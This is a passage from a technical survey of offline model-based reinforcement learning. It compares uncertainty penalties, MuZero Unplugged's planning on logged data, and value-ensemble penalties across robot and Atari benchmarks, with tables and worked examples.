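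The same paper tests LOMPO on a real robot arm that has to close a desk drawer, using one overhead camera. The log was 1,000 trajectories that an exploration algorithm had collected for an earlier project, and most showed the arm doing things unrelated to the drawer. The log contained no rewards, so Rafailov and colleagues labelled 200 images by hand as "open" or "closed", trained a classifier on them, and used its estimated probability that the drawer was closed as the reward.

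In 24 of 25 test runs, the arm reached the handle, hooked it and pushed the drawer in. It shut the drawer completely in 19 runs (76%). The unpenalised method and two other baselines never succeeded, and none of them found the right handle.

In the remaining five runs, the arm pushed the drawer but did not quite shut it. Rafailov and colleagues suspect that the classifier scored slightly open drawers as closed. A penalty on the dynamics does not protect against this kind of error. If the arm stops with the drawer a centimetre open and the reward head scores it as closed, pushing further would not increase the reward. The penalty may be small too, because the members can all correctly predict that the drawer will stay where it is. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the reward is given.

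*Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses rollouts that predict states instead of latents from images. It penalises the variance across ensemble members, averaged over all predicted state changes and the predicted reward. Such a penalty can catch rewards that the members extrapolate differently, but it would probably miss the drawer error, because members that learn from one classifier's mistaken rewards would all learn the same mistake.

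The drawer test is also weak evidence about closeness to the data. It measured whether the drawer shut, and the arm could have shut it with motions unlike the logged ones.

### Offline DreamerV2 and the V-D4RL benchmark

LOMPO's developers evaluated it on logs they had made themselves. *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2022) introduced a public benchmark, V-D4RL, which follows the conventions of D4RL but replaces joint measurements with images. Its three simulated robots are a two-legged walker, a running cheetah and a humanoid with 21 joints. Most logs contain 100,000 transitions. Some logs record random or expert behaviour. "Medium" logs come from a fixed mediocre policy, "mixed" logs come from that policy's training, and "medium-expert" logs join a medium log to an expert one.

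They also introduced a second penalised latent method, Offline DreamerV2. It uses a later version of Dreamer, whose latent state includes a set of categories instead of a continuous random vector, and an ensemble of seven members. Its reward is

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ Σ_k ( μ_k(s, a) − μ*(s, a) )²,

where μ_k is the prediction of member k and μ* is the average over members. The predictions are logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. The formula covers only disagreement between the members' mean predictions. Lu and colleagues left out the other half of the ensemble's variance, the spread that each member predicts by itself, because they found it uninformative. MOPO's penalty consists entirely of that kind of spread.

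The table shows average scores over six training runs, with the standard deviation for the two penalised methods. DrQ+BC is a model-free method with an added term that rewards imitating the log. The last column gives the average return of the logged episodes on the same scale.

| Log | Offline DreamerV2 | LOMPO | DrQ+BC | Cloning | Logged average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, random | 28.7 ± 13.0 | 21.9 ± 8.1 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
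| Walker, mixed | 56.5 ± 18.1 | 34.7 ± 19.7 | 28.7 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| Walker, medium | 34.1 ± 19.7 | 43.4 ± 11.1 | 46.8 | 40.9 | 44.0 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 43.9 ± 34.4 | 39.2 ± 19.5 | 86.4 | 47.7 | 70.4 |
| Walker, expert | 4.8 ± 0.6 | 5.3 ± 7.7 | 68.4 | 91.5 | 97.0 |
| Cheetah, random | 31.7 ± 2.7 | 11.4 ± 5.1 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Cheetah, mixed | 61.6 ± 1.0 | 36.3 ± 13.6 | 44.8 | 25.0 | 19.1 |
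| Cheetah, medium | 17.2 ± 3.5 | 16.4 ± 8.3 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| Cheetah, medium-expert | 10.4 ± 3.5 | 11.9 ± 1.9 | 50.6 | 57.5 | 70.7 |
| Cheetah, expert | 10.9 ± 3.2 | 14.0 ± 3.8 | 34.5 | 67.4 | 89.1 |

Offline DreamerV2 scores highest on the random and mixed logs of both the walker and the cheetah. LOMPO comes second on three of these four logs and falls behind DrQ+BC on the mixed cheetah log. On the expert logs the order reverses, and both penalised methods score about 5 on the walker, where cloning scores 91.5. On the humanoid, neither scores above 0.2 on any log, while cloning scores 18.8 on the mixed one.

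These scores also give some evidence of whether the policy stayed near the data. The worst episode in the walker's expert log scored 90.9, so a policy that averages 4.8 is clearly not reproducing the logged behaviour, and the penalty did not keep it near the data. The good scores are harder to interpret. The best episode in the random walker log scored 7.5, and Offline DreamerV2 averaged 28.7. It may have recombined moments from the log or moved in ways the log never shows, and the return alone is not enough to determine which.

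### Why the penalty failed on expert data

Lu and colleagues trace the failure to the penalty. They trained one model on each walker log and computed its penalty on the same 1,024 states from the random log. The penalty should be largest for the model trained only on expert walking, because its training data doesn't include the flailing found in the random log.

| Log that the model learned from | Average penalty | Standard deviation |
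|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.223 | 0.040 |
| Mixed | 0.226 | 0.035 |
| Medium | 0.341 | 0.034 |
| Medium-expert | 0.338 | 0.034 |
| Expert | 0.262 | 0.020 |

The expert-trained model's penalty was well below the medium-trained model's and only slightly above that of the model trained on the random log itself. It also varied the least from state to state. A nearly constant penalty hardly affects the choice of policy, because it lowers every policy's return by about the same amount. A larger λ would not fix this, since it would mostly increase the constant part.

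One possible cause that Lu and colleagues mention is that the ensemble predicts only the random part of the latent state, while a single shared network computes the recurrent part. In Offline DreamerV2, the recurrent part is the only input to the ensemble members, so the action affects their predictions only through the shared network. If that network represents an unfamiliar action much like a familiar one, all seven members will predict much what they would for the familiar action, and so will agree.

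More expert data barely helped Offline DreamerV2. Increasing the expert logs from 100,000 to 500,000 transitions raised its score from 4.8 to 7.1 on the walker and from 10.9 to 11.3 on the cheetah. The same increase in the medium walker log raised the score from 34.1 to 61.3. The problem with the expert logs therefore seems to be how narrow they are.

The ablations vary the training settings. Lengthening latent rollouts from 5 steps to 15, the usual value when DreamerV2 learns online, lowered the average score by 15.8%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to model exploitation despite the penalty, because no new data from the environment corrects the model's errors. Shortening the rollouts to 2 steps lowered the average by 6.1%, which they attribute to the policy having less room to improve on the logged data. Reducing the batch size from 64 sequences to 16 lowered it most, by 21.6%. The paper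 reports no run with λ set to zero, so its results do not show how much the penalty contributes to the good scores on random and mixed data.

### The logs behind LOMPO's results

LOMPO scored 75.8 on its developers' expert walker log and 5.3 on V-D4RL's. Lu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the logs. Returns in LOMPO's expert log have a standard deviation of 81.6 on a scale of 0 to 1,000, compared with 12.4 in V-D4RL's. LOMPO's medium-expert log is also unusually diverse. It comes from the second half of an agent's training and contains a continuous range of skill levels, whereas D4RL medium-expert logs conventionally combine data from two fixed policies.

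Lu and colleagues then reran the methods on LOMPO's own walker logs. They could not determine how the original paper normalised its scores, so their own may be on a different scale.

| LOMPO's walker log | LOMPO | Offline DreamerV2 | DrQ+BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | 61.3 ± 9.1 | 76.3 ± 3.1 | 31.1 ± 3.7 |
| Medium-expert | 69.0 ± 24.1 | 72.3 ± 20.1 | 73.3 ± 3.5 |
| Expert | 52.4 ± 35.7 | 59.4 ± 26.6 | 90.8 ± 2.2 |

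Both penalised methods do far better on this expert log than on V-D4RL's, although the two logs have the same robot, the same number of transitions and similar average returns. This supports the view that these methods need varied data. The wide spread between runs is another reason to be cautious about the original LOMPO results, which had no error estimates. *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later reported that its method consistently outperformed both LOMPO and DrQ+BC on V-D4RL.

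### Backgrounds that dominate the penalty

Latents trained by reconstruction encode the background as well as the robot, and the background can distort the penalty. *SeMOPO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced image datasets in which traffic videos play behind a simulated robot. A model that has to reconstruct these images must also predict the traffic, and its ensemble members disagree when the traffic is hard to predict, so the policy is penalised for things it cannot control. In examples from the cheetah task, Offline DreamerV2's penalty was similar for frames with similar backgrounds even when the robot was moving very differently.

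SeMOPO divides the latent state into a part that depends on the agent's actions and a part that evolves without them. The decoder needs both parts to rebuild the image, but the penalty and the policy use only the first. To help the model learn this division, training starts with one trajectory at a time, because the effects of actions are easier to identify within a single trajectory than in data mixed from many policies.

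On a scale set by the lowest and highest returns in the logs, SeMOPO scored 0.77 on the random walker log, compared with 0.27 for Offline DreamerV2 and 0.22 for LOMPO. On the hopping robot's medium-replay log, SeMOPO scored 0.91 and the other two scored 0.00. SeMOPO's advantage over LOMPO was smaller on random data from a car-racing game, where it scored 0.93 and LOMPO scored 0.86. On the medium walker log, cloning scored 0.69 and SeMOPO 0.45.

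The gain does not all come from a better penalty, because SeMOPO's policy also receives a latent state without the traffic. The method assumes that the two parts evolve independently, which would be false if, for instance, the arm knocked over an object in the background.

SeMOPO discards information that the agent's actions don't affect, whereas a value-trained encoder discards information that doesn't affect reward. SeMOPO would keep the gripper's position next to the drawer, because the agent controls it, but a value-only encoder might drop it.

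### Combining the penalty with imitation

Some of LOMPO's developers later built *MOTO* (Rafailov, Hatch and colleagues, 2024), which first learns from a log and then continues to learn in the environment. Its penalty is the standard deviation of the ensemble members' logits. The policy's loss also includes a term that rewards imitating successful logged trajectories.

Unlike LOMPO, MOTO does not store imagined latent states for later use. MOTO argues that stored states cause trouble once new data change the encoder, because they then belong to an outdated latent space. As with the ensemble, latent vectors are comparable only if they come from the same encoder. This problem does not affect LOMPO in a purely offline setting, where the encoder stays fixed while the policy learns.

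In a simulated kitchen, the robot had to complete four tasks with different objects, using only camera images. After further learning in the environment, MOTO succeeded in 100% of attempts with one log and 90.5% with another that contained no complete solution. DreamerV2, which has neither the penalty nor the imitation term, reached 77.5% and 13.5%, and LOMPO made very little progress. Although these results include learning in the environment, the ablations are relevant to the offline case because removing either the penalty or the imitation term lowered performance.

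The videos from these experiments show that a policy can earn a high return without staying near the data. Versions with neither the penalty nor the imitation term learned to knock the kettle into place and to hit the light switch with the robot's head, instead of grasping objects with the gripper. These actions could earn the reward because it depended on where the objects ended up. The paper reports no such behaviour in the regularised versions. It attributes the problem to the missing imitation term, but the comparison does not show whether the penalty alone would have prevented it.

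### Uncertainty as a limit, and recent tests on robots

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use a latent model's uncertainty as a limit instead of a penalty. They set the limit with conformal prediction, a statistical method that calibrates a threshold on held-out data, and treat predictions with uncertainty above it as unreliable. A filter then computes the combinations of latent state and uncertainty from which the robot can still avoid both known failures and regions where predictions are unreliable. It can override the actions of any policy. In simulation and on a real arm with a camera, Seo and colleagues report that the filter detected potentially unsafe situations early and proposed safe actions close to the training data. As with MOReL's HALT state, the aim is to keep the robot out of unreliable regions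 however high the predicted reward. The filter still depends on an uncertainty estimate that rises when the robot leaves the data, and Offline DreamerV2's estimate failed to do so after training on expert walking.

Few of these experiments record both the states the policy visits and the reward it earns. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model Training* (2026) records both for a four-legged robot, using a model that predicts joint angles. Without a penalty, the policy earned more reward in the model but visited states about which the model was more uncertain. A larger λ reduced this uncertainty, lowered the imagined reward and brought it closer to the reward in simulation. The penalty did steer the policy in this experiment, as measured by the model's own uncertainty, but the paper reports no independent measure of distance from the logged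 data.

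## MuZero Unplugged: planning on logged data without a penalty

MuZero Unplugged learns from a fixed log with no explicit uncertainty penalty. It subtracts nothing from the predicted reward, and it has no ensemble and no term that keeps the policy close to the logged actions. Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* as ordinary MuZero run entirely on stored trajectories. They say it could be combined with penalties like those of MOPO, MOReL and LOMPO, but leave this for future work.

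MuZero Unplugged is hard to reconcile with the view that offline planning needs pessimism. It trains its latent states only to predict reward, value and policy, so they may merge situations that differ in the world. A tree search then looks for the best actions in that latent space. Yet the method outscored every other offline method in its developers' Atari comparison. Either the procedure limits the damage from model errors, or the logs were broad enough that the errors did little damage, and there is some evidence for both.

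### Reanalyse: new targets for old data

MuZero normally plays, stores its games and trains on them. Reanalyse is the part of training that returns to stored games and computes new targets for them with the latest network. In online training, a chosen fraction of the targets comes from Reanalyse and the rest from fresh play. Setting the fraction to 100% gives MuZero Unplugged. For a logged moment t, a training step goes as follows:

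1. The encoder turns the logged observations up to t into a latent state.
2. The dynamics network rolls this latent state forward K steps along the actions in the log (K was 5 in the Atari experiments). At each step, the network predicts a reward, a value and a policy prior.
3. For each logged moment from t to t + K, the encoder computes a latent state from the real observations, and a tree search starts from there. The search is free to try actions that the log does not contain.
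4. The search results become training targets, and the network's predictions move towards them.

The search runs many simulations. Each one starts at the encoded state and follows actions through the tree until it reaches a latent state not yet in the tree. The dynamics network computes that state, and the value head estimates its value. The search then uses this estimate and the rewards predicted on the way to update the values of the actions that led there. After the last simulation, the share of visits that each action received at the starting state is the new policy target, and the average value over the tree is the search's estimate of the starting state's value.

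Suppose the log contains an image of the arm pushing the drawer slowly from the side. Reanalyse encodes the image, simulates slow and fast pushes in latent space without moving the arm, and trains the policy towards whichever push the search visited more. When the same image comes up later in training, the network has changed, so the search gives a different target.

### Three losses, three degrees of contact with the log

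MuZero Unplugged minimises the same sum of reward, value and policy losses as MuZero, but the three targets depend on the log to different degrees. The reward target is the logged reward. In Atari, the value target combines the next five logged rewards with a value estimate from an older copy of the network. The policy target is the share of search visits each action receives, which depends on the log only through the network and the starting state.

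The dynamics network learns only through these predictions. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) calls this implicit learning of the latent dynamics and studies it in linear systems with quadratic costs, where it is possible to prove results about MuZero-style latents. No comparable proof exists for games or robots. Training also never checks the dynamics network's predictions for actions outside the log.

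### How the policy prior steers the search

At each latent state z in the tree, the search follows the action with the highest value of

Q(z, a) + c · P(a | z) · √(Σ_b N(z, b)) / (1 + N(z, a)).

Q is the action's estimated value so far, N is the number of visits, and P is the policy prior. The factor c grows very slowly with the number of visits and stays near 1.25 in a search of ordinary size. The second term is large for actions that the prior favours and the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as an action is visited more, so the estimated values matter more.

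The two-state drawer model shows how much the prior restrains the search. With returns divided by 10 so that they run from 0 to 1, the model values a slow push on an open drawer at 0.82 and a fast push at 0.90, although a fast push from the side actually earns nothing. If the prior gives the fast push a probability of 10% and the search runs 50 simulations, the fast push gets about 8 visits, or 15%. A planner that used only the values would have chosen the fast push.

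But the prior is then trained to match these visit shares. If the network fits them exactly and the values stay the same, the next search gives the fast push 23% of the visits, and the fifth search gives it 57%. The prior slows the drift towards the model's mistake but doesn't stop it, and in offline training the agent never tries the push and sees it fail.

### What ties the planner to the data

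Besides using the prior, the method stays close to the log by starting every training search from a logged situation, so at least the first latent state comes from real observations. After that, the search can choose actions that aren't in the log and go deeper than K steps, although the dynamics network is trained to predict at most K steps ahead and only along logged actions. When the trained agent acts, each search starts from wherever the agent's earlier actions have led, which may be outside the support of the data.

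Logged rewards keep the reward head accurate for actions in the log. Schrittwieser and colleagues acknowledge that the network cannot learn the right reward for an action that never occurs in the data, and they describe this as a limit on how much the policy can improve. It can also make the policy worse, because the network may predict too high a reward for such an action.

The five-step return includes rewards that the behaviour policy earned, which moves the value of a logged state towards what happened next in the log. Schrittwieser and colleagues knew this might bias the values, because the policy they were training would have acted differently. In an online Atari run where Reanalyse produced 99.5% of the targets, the five-step return still did better than the search's value estimate, with a median score of 127% of human level against 115%. For the drawer, such returns would set the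 value of slow pushes from the side at about the right level, but they contain no information about fast pushes. In the continuous control tasks, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the value head only on the search's estimate, so the logged returns do not affect the values there.

In continuous control, the search is linked to the data differently. A motor command can take infinitely many values, so the search considers only a sample of actions from the policy. Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023) give the search rule for this case in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. The rule corrects the prior for how often each action was sampled. When the actions are sampled from the prior, as in their implementation, the correction cancels the prior, so 20 different sampled actions each get a weight of 1/20. The prior then determines which actions the search considers,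 but doesn't favor any of them.

An untrained policy is unlikely to sample the logged actions, and the search can't evaluate an action outside its sample. Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore add the logged action to the sample at the starting state and give it a prior of 25%. On a scale where the best possible return is 1,000, this made the difference between success and failure on most tasks:

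| Task | Return with the logged action | Return without it | Action dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cheetah | 799 | 101 | 6 |
| Running humanoid | 633 | 3 | 21 |
| Inserting a ball | 557 | 21 | 5 |
| Swimming fish | 585 | 80 | 5 |
| Inserting a peg | 433 | 90 | 5 |
| Standing walker | 760 | 736 | 6 |

Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute the failures to the agent's inability to learn about good actions it never considered. The low scores could also come from searches that compared only unlogged actions, whose values the model may get badly wrong. The table fits both explanations. In either case, adding the logged action is weaker than a constraint, because the search must consider what the behaviour policy did but can still prefer another action. The logged action is also added only at the first step of a search.

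### Results on Atari

The main test used RL Unplugged, a public collection of logs that includes 46 Atari games with 200 million frames each. The logs come from training DQN, an older game-playing agent. On the scale below, 0% is a random policy and 100% is the DQN agent that produced the data. Schrittwieser and colleagues kept all the settings they used online, so they had no λ to tune.

MuZero Unplugged reached a median of 265.3%. The strongest competitor, critic regularised regression (CRR), reached 155.6%. CRR is a model-free method that imitates logged actions selectively, based on their estimated value. Plain imitation with the MuZero network reached 54.0%. MuZero Unplugged did at least as well as the DQN agent in 44 games and slightly worse in two.

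Some gains are very large. In *Wizard of Wor*, a random policy scores 687, the DQN agent 1,788 and MuZero Unplugged 40,651. An agent that plays this much better probably reaches situations that are rare or absent in the log, although the score does not prove it.

An ablation separates the contributions of training and search. The columns differ in how the network was trained, and the rows differ in how the trained agent chose its actions. The numbers are median scores in per cent.

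| How the agent acts | Imitation, no model | Imitation, 1-step model | Imitation, 5-step model | CRR, 5-step model | Reanalyse, 5-step model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from the policy | 60.6 | 61.4 | 54.0 | 155.6 | 203.2 |
| Picks the highest value | 92.2 | 105.0 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 239.9 |
| Runs a tree search | – | 137.3 | 169.7 | 172.5 | 265.3 |

Most of the gain comes from using search to make training targets. With Reanalyse, the policy scores 203.2% even when it acts without search, compared with 54.0% for the policy that imitates the log. Searching when it acts adds another 62 points.

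The model also helps for reasons that have little to do with planning. Agents that imitate the log can act by picking the action with the highest value, which involves looking only one step ahead. Even so, training the model over five steps instead of one raised their score from 105.0% to 159.2% when they acted this way. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that predicting further ahead improves the latent state.

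### Small logs and narrow logs

The Atari logs cover a wide range of play because they contain 200 million frames recorded while an agent was learning. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained on 1% and 10% of the data for five games. The comparison below is with CQL, the model-free method that lowers the estimated value of actions outside the log.

| Game | CQL, 1% | MuZero Unplugged, 1% | CQL, 10% | MuZero Unplugged, 10% |
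|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 592 | 27,221 | 156 | 40,554 |
| Breakout | 61.1 | 251.9 | 269.3 | 485.8 |
| Pong | 19.3 | −16.2 | 18.5 | 15.6 |
| Qbert | 14,012 | 6,953 | 13,856 | 16,818 |
| Seaquest | 779 | 4,964 | 3,674 | 8,556 |

On 1% of the data, the unpenalised planner outscores CQL by a wide margin in *Asterix* and also beats it in *Breakout* and *Seaquest*. In *Qbert* it reaches half of CQL's score. In *Pong* it is barely better than a random policy, which scores about −20, while CQL nearly always wins. With ten times as much data, the *Pong* agent recovers and the *Qbert* agent overtakes CQL. So pessimism isn't necessary on every small log, but MuZero Unplugged can fail on one where a pessimistic method succeeds.

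The control tasks in RL Unplugged show a similar weakness. MuZero Unplugged had the best score on six of the nine tasks, including all the hardest. On the easiest, swinging up a pole on a cart, the log contained only 40 episodes, and the method finished at 343, while the best older offline method reached 869. Its score peaked early in training and then fell, which Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute to overfitting of the model and the value function. Choosing the best checkpoint from each run would have raised the score to 594, but this requires testing in the environment, which an offline agent cannot do. Shrinking the network also helped, with a score of 605 at 32 units per layer compared with 259 at 512.

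A log's variety may matter more than its size. Kang and colleagues rebuilt MuZero Unplugged with small networks and ran it on D4RL, where many logs come from one or two fixed policies. The table includes soft actor-critic, a standard online algorithm with no safeguard for offline use. The scores are averages computed from the individual results for three simulated robots.

| D4RL log | MuZero Unplugged | Soft actor-critic | Cloning | CQL, improved version |
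|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 9.1 | 12.6 | 56.3 | 67.0 |
| Medium-replay | 37.5 | 14.5 | 35.0 | 74.9 |
| Medium-expert | 0.2 | 3.3 | 65.2 | 97.4 |

MuZero Unplugged is competitive with cloning only on the medium-replay logs, which record an agent's training up to a mediocre level of skill. It scores almost nothing on the medium-expert logs, which contain a lot of excellent behaviour. On six control tasks from RL Unplugged, the same implementation had the highest total score of the nine methods compared, with soft actor-critic close behind. Kang and colleagues conclude that MuZero Unplugged behaves like an ordinary algorithm that relies on data containing both good and bad actions. They suggest adding conservative constraints to the tree search.

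Part of the failure may come from their implementation. They describe a search over 20 actions sampled from the policy and do not mention adding the logged action. On the cheetah running task from RL Unplugged, their agent scored 166, while the original scored 101 without the logged action and 799 with it. If their search did leave out the logged action, the D4RL results are weaker evidence about the method as its developers designed it. The results still resemble those of Offline DreamerV2, which had a penalty and also did well on varied logs and badly on expert ones.

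### When more search makes things worse

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* that tree search is poorly suited to logged data. When the search reaches latent states outside the region covered by the log, the predicted reward, value and next state may all be wrong. Each further step starts from a latent state that is already wrong, so the errors compound. They tested four hypotheses on three small tasks: catching a falling object, balancing a pole on a cart, and driving an underpowered car up a hill.

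First, MuZero Unplugged's score fell as data was removed and was poor when only 1% remained. Second, its return in the catching task dropped from 0.98 to 0.40, out of a maximum of 1, when random actions replaced half of the logged agent's actions. The full-scale Atari agents coped with milder randomness, in games that ignored the chosen action a quarter of the time and repeated the previous one.

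The third hypothesis was that the method is sensitive to the size of the dynamics network. With 10% of the data, it worked best with 1,024 hidden units and much worse with smaller networks. The fourth hypothesis was about the search. With too few simulations the agent learned nothing, and with many simulations and no depth limit it also performed poorly. Limiting the depth removed much of the problem. This result is the most direct evidence that a search can exploit an offline model, because only the amount of lookahead changes, not the network or the data.

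Their alternative, ROSMO, looks one step ahead. For each action, the model predicts a reward r̂ and a next latent state z′, and the policy target is

P(a | z) · exp( r̂ + γ v(z′) − v(z) ) / Z,

where v is the value head and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The exponent is the action's estimated advantage, meaning how much better it is than the state's usual value. ROSMO also has an explicit tie to the data, a loss term that imitates logged actions whose estimated advantage is positive.

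In the noisy catching task, ROSMO scored 0.92 and MuZero Unplugged scored 0.40. On 12 Atari games, ROSMO reached 194% of the data-collecting agent's level, compared with 151% for MuZero Unplugged, when averaged over the middle half of the results. Liu and colleagues call this a 43% improvement, but the gap is 43 percentage points, which is a relative improvement of 28%. ROSMO reached 150% in about 1 hour, while MuZero Unplugged took 17.8 hours.

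The comparison favours ROSMO, which needs less computation, because Liu and colleagues used a scaled-down network and only 20 simulations per search. Even so, MuZero Unplugged scored higher in 5 of the 12 games. The largest gap was in *Phoenix*, where ROSMO scored 21,550 and MuZero Unplugged 6,104, but the full-size original had scored 32,533. The result therefore supports one-step lookahead when computing power is limited, but does not show that deep search must fail offline.

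Looking only one step ahead stops errors from compounding, but an error in the first step remains. In the drawer model, the fast push has an advantage of 9 − 8.18 = 0.82. If its prior is 10%, ROSMO's target probability for it is about 20%, so the policy drifts towards the same mistake. Liu and colleagues added the imitation term to address this problem. Removing the term left final scores similar or slightly lower on the full Atari logs, but lowered them much more on 1% of the data. Imitating logged actions seems to matter most when the log covers little, which is also when an implicit restraint is least reliable.

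Liu and colleagues also tried explicit pessimism on *Ms. Pac-Man* by building a version of MOReL that halts wherever an ensemble of DreamerV2-style models disagrees. It scored 1,476, compared with 2,733 for cloning and 4,539 for MuZero Unplugged. The result shows that a method with a penalty can do worse than a planner without one, but it is weak evidence about penalties in general because it covers one game and the methods also differ in their latent states and planners.

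### Does the prior keep the search where the model is accurate?

The study of MuZero's model by He examined this directly. The researchers trained agents online in three deterministic environments: Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and *Breakout*. They then compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total reward the sequence actually earned.

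For the agent's own policy, the model's error was close to zero over very short sequences and grew steadily with length, up to the 5 or 10 steps over which the model had trained. To test other policies, the researchers took states that the agent visits and evaluated every possible sequence of 4 actions (8 in Cart Pole). The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. Models from early in training were also inaccurate for the better policies that the same agent developed later, clearly in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and less so in *Breakout*. If a model doesn't predict higher value for a better policy, a search using that model has no basis for favouring it.

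Next, they replaced the policy prior with equal probabilities for all actions. In Cart Pole, search without the learned prior worked to some extent, though much less well than with the true dynamics. In Lunar Lander and *Breakout* it failed completely. To isolate the model, the researchers had also replaced the value head with random rollouts of up to 128 steps inside the model. Full MuZero estimates a value after a few steps, so it depends less on long predictions and might suffer less from losing its prior.

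The prior could help by avoiding model errors or only by saving time. To find out which, the researchers measured the model's error in Cart Pole along the paths each search simulated. With the prior, the search stayed closer to the actions the agent usually takes, and the error was smaller. They suggest that the prior indirectly accounts for the model's uncertainty. They made this comparison only in Cart Pole and at one early point in training.

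Some of these findings should carry over to a fixed log. An offline model also learns from a limited set of action sequences, and there is no reason to expect it to be more accurate on other sequences than a model trained online. Its errors may well be worse, because no new data corrects them.

The finding about the prior applies less well to MuZero Unplugged. An online agent collects its data by searching, and its prior learns to imitate those searches, so the actions that the prior favours are also common in the training data. In MuZero Unplugged, a different policy generated the log. The prior still learns to imitate the agent's own searches, and in Atari no part of the loss trains it on the logged actions. At the start of training, it contains no information about those actions. Later, it keeps the search close to the actions that earlier searches favoured, which the log may or may not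 support.

A prior that imitates the logged actions would restore the link, and the Atari ablation includes one. With the five-step model, search guided by the imitating prior scored 169.7%, against 265.3% with the prior trained by Reanalyse. On these broad logs, the agent scored higher when its prior could depart from the behaviour policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues report only scores, so it is unknown how far either agent went from the data.

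## Penalising disagreement between value heads

MuZero Unplugged plans in reward-shaped latents with no explicit penalty. Feng, Hansen and colleagues (2023) add one to a similar planner in *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World*. They train several value heads on the same latent state and subtract a multiple of the spread among the heads' predictions. They aimed to train a robot's model on logged data and then improve it with at most 20 real trials. The penalty applies before the first trial, so their results from that stage show how it works offline.

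### Learning values only from logged actions

The model is TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, and its latent is self-predictive but partly shaped by reward. The self-prediction, reward and value terms in its loss have weights of 20, 0.5 and 0.1, but the terms differ in scale, so the weights don't measure how much each term shapes the latent.

A value head Q(z, a) estimates the return from taking action a in latent state z. TD-MPC normally trains it towards the observed reward plus the discounted value of the next latent state, assuming the agent then takes the action the policy prior prefers. That action may never appear in a fixed log. If the head overrates it, the error enters the target and spreads to earlier states.

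Feng and colleagues avoid this with a rule from implicit Q-learning (IQL), a model-free offline method. They add a network V(z) and use r + γV(z′) as the target for every value head. V itself learns only from logged actions, by minimising

|τ − 1[Q(z, a) < V(z)]| · (Q(z, a) − V(z))²,

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.9, an error counts nine times as much when V is too low as when it is too high. If half the logged actions in a situation are worth 4 and half are worth 9, V settles at 8.5 instead of the average of 6.5. It therefore approximates the value of the better logged actions without asking about any others. The policy prior also learns from logged actions alone, and it imitates those with a high estimated advantage more strongly.

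### The penalty in the planner

The planner still considers actions outside the log. Before each real action, it samples 512 action sequences, a tenth of them from the policy prior and the rest from a normal distribution. It rolls each one out for five steps in latent space, scores it, and moves the distribution towards the best. The score of a sequence with horizon h is

γ^h ( Q(z_h, a_h) − λu_h ) + Σ_{t=0…h−1} γ^t ( R(z_t, a_t) − λu_t ),

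where R is the reward head and u_t is the standard deviation of the five value heads' predictions for z_t and a_t. For the final value Q, the planner takes the lower of two randomly chosen heads. This is mildly pessimistic even when λ is zero. If the heads' predictions were independent draws from a normal distribution, the lower of two would on average be 0.56 standard deviations below the mean.

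Each value head estimates the whole remaining return, so uncertainty about one distant outcome can add to the penalty at every step. If the spread between heads stays at u throughout a five-step plan and γ is 0.99, the penalties total about 5.85λu. Feng and colleagues set λ to 1 for a robot arm and a walking robot, 3 for a maze task and 20 for a hopping robot, so the total for the hopping robot could be about 117u. They do not prove that the penalty is admissible.

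The researchers ensembled only the value heads because this was light enough to run on a real robot. They acknowledge that an ensemble of every component might estimate the uncertainty better.

### Two plans for the drawer

This example again uses the small drawer world, with γ = 0.9 and the gripper at the side. The model has learned only from slow pushes and wrongly predicts that a fast push works there.

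With a horizon of two steps, a plan of two slow pushes has expected rewards of 0 and 0.5 and a final value of 9.55, so its return is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 9.55 = 8.18. A plan that starts with a fast push has predicted rewards of 0 and 1 and a final value of 10, so its return is 9.

Suppose the five heads assign the slow push values of 8.0, 8.0, 8.2, 8.4 and 8.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2. They assign the unfamiliar fast push values of 7, 7, 9, 11 and 11, with a standard deviation of 2. Let the standard deviation be 0.2 at all later steps, and let λ be 1.

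| | Slow pushes | Fast push first |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted return | 8.18 | 9.00 |
| Spread at the three steps | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 2.0, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Discounted penalty | 0.54 | 2.34 |
| Penalised return | 7.64 | 6.66 |

The planner now pushes slowly, as it would for any λ above about 0.46. Almost all of the difference comes from the first step. After the fast push, the model predicts a shut drawer, which is a familiar state, so the rest of the plan incurs little penalty even though it depends on a false prediction.

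### Results before any finetuning

The simulated tasks include pushing and lifting a cube with an arm, using camera images, and walking on four legs. The others, from D4RL, are a hopping robot and AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot must cross a maze, although in the log it runs between other places. The scores below are success rates for the arm and normalised returns elsewhere. TD-MPC was trained on the same logs without the changes, and IQL is the model-free method that the value rule comes from.

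| Task and log | TD-MPC | IQL | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, medium | 14.0 | 39.0 | 35.0 |
| Push, medium-replay | 59.0 | 22.0 | 45.0 |
| Pick, both logs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hopper, medium | 0.8 | 66.3 | 49.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 13.4 | 76.5 | 84.4 |
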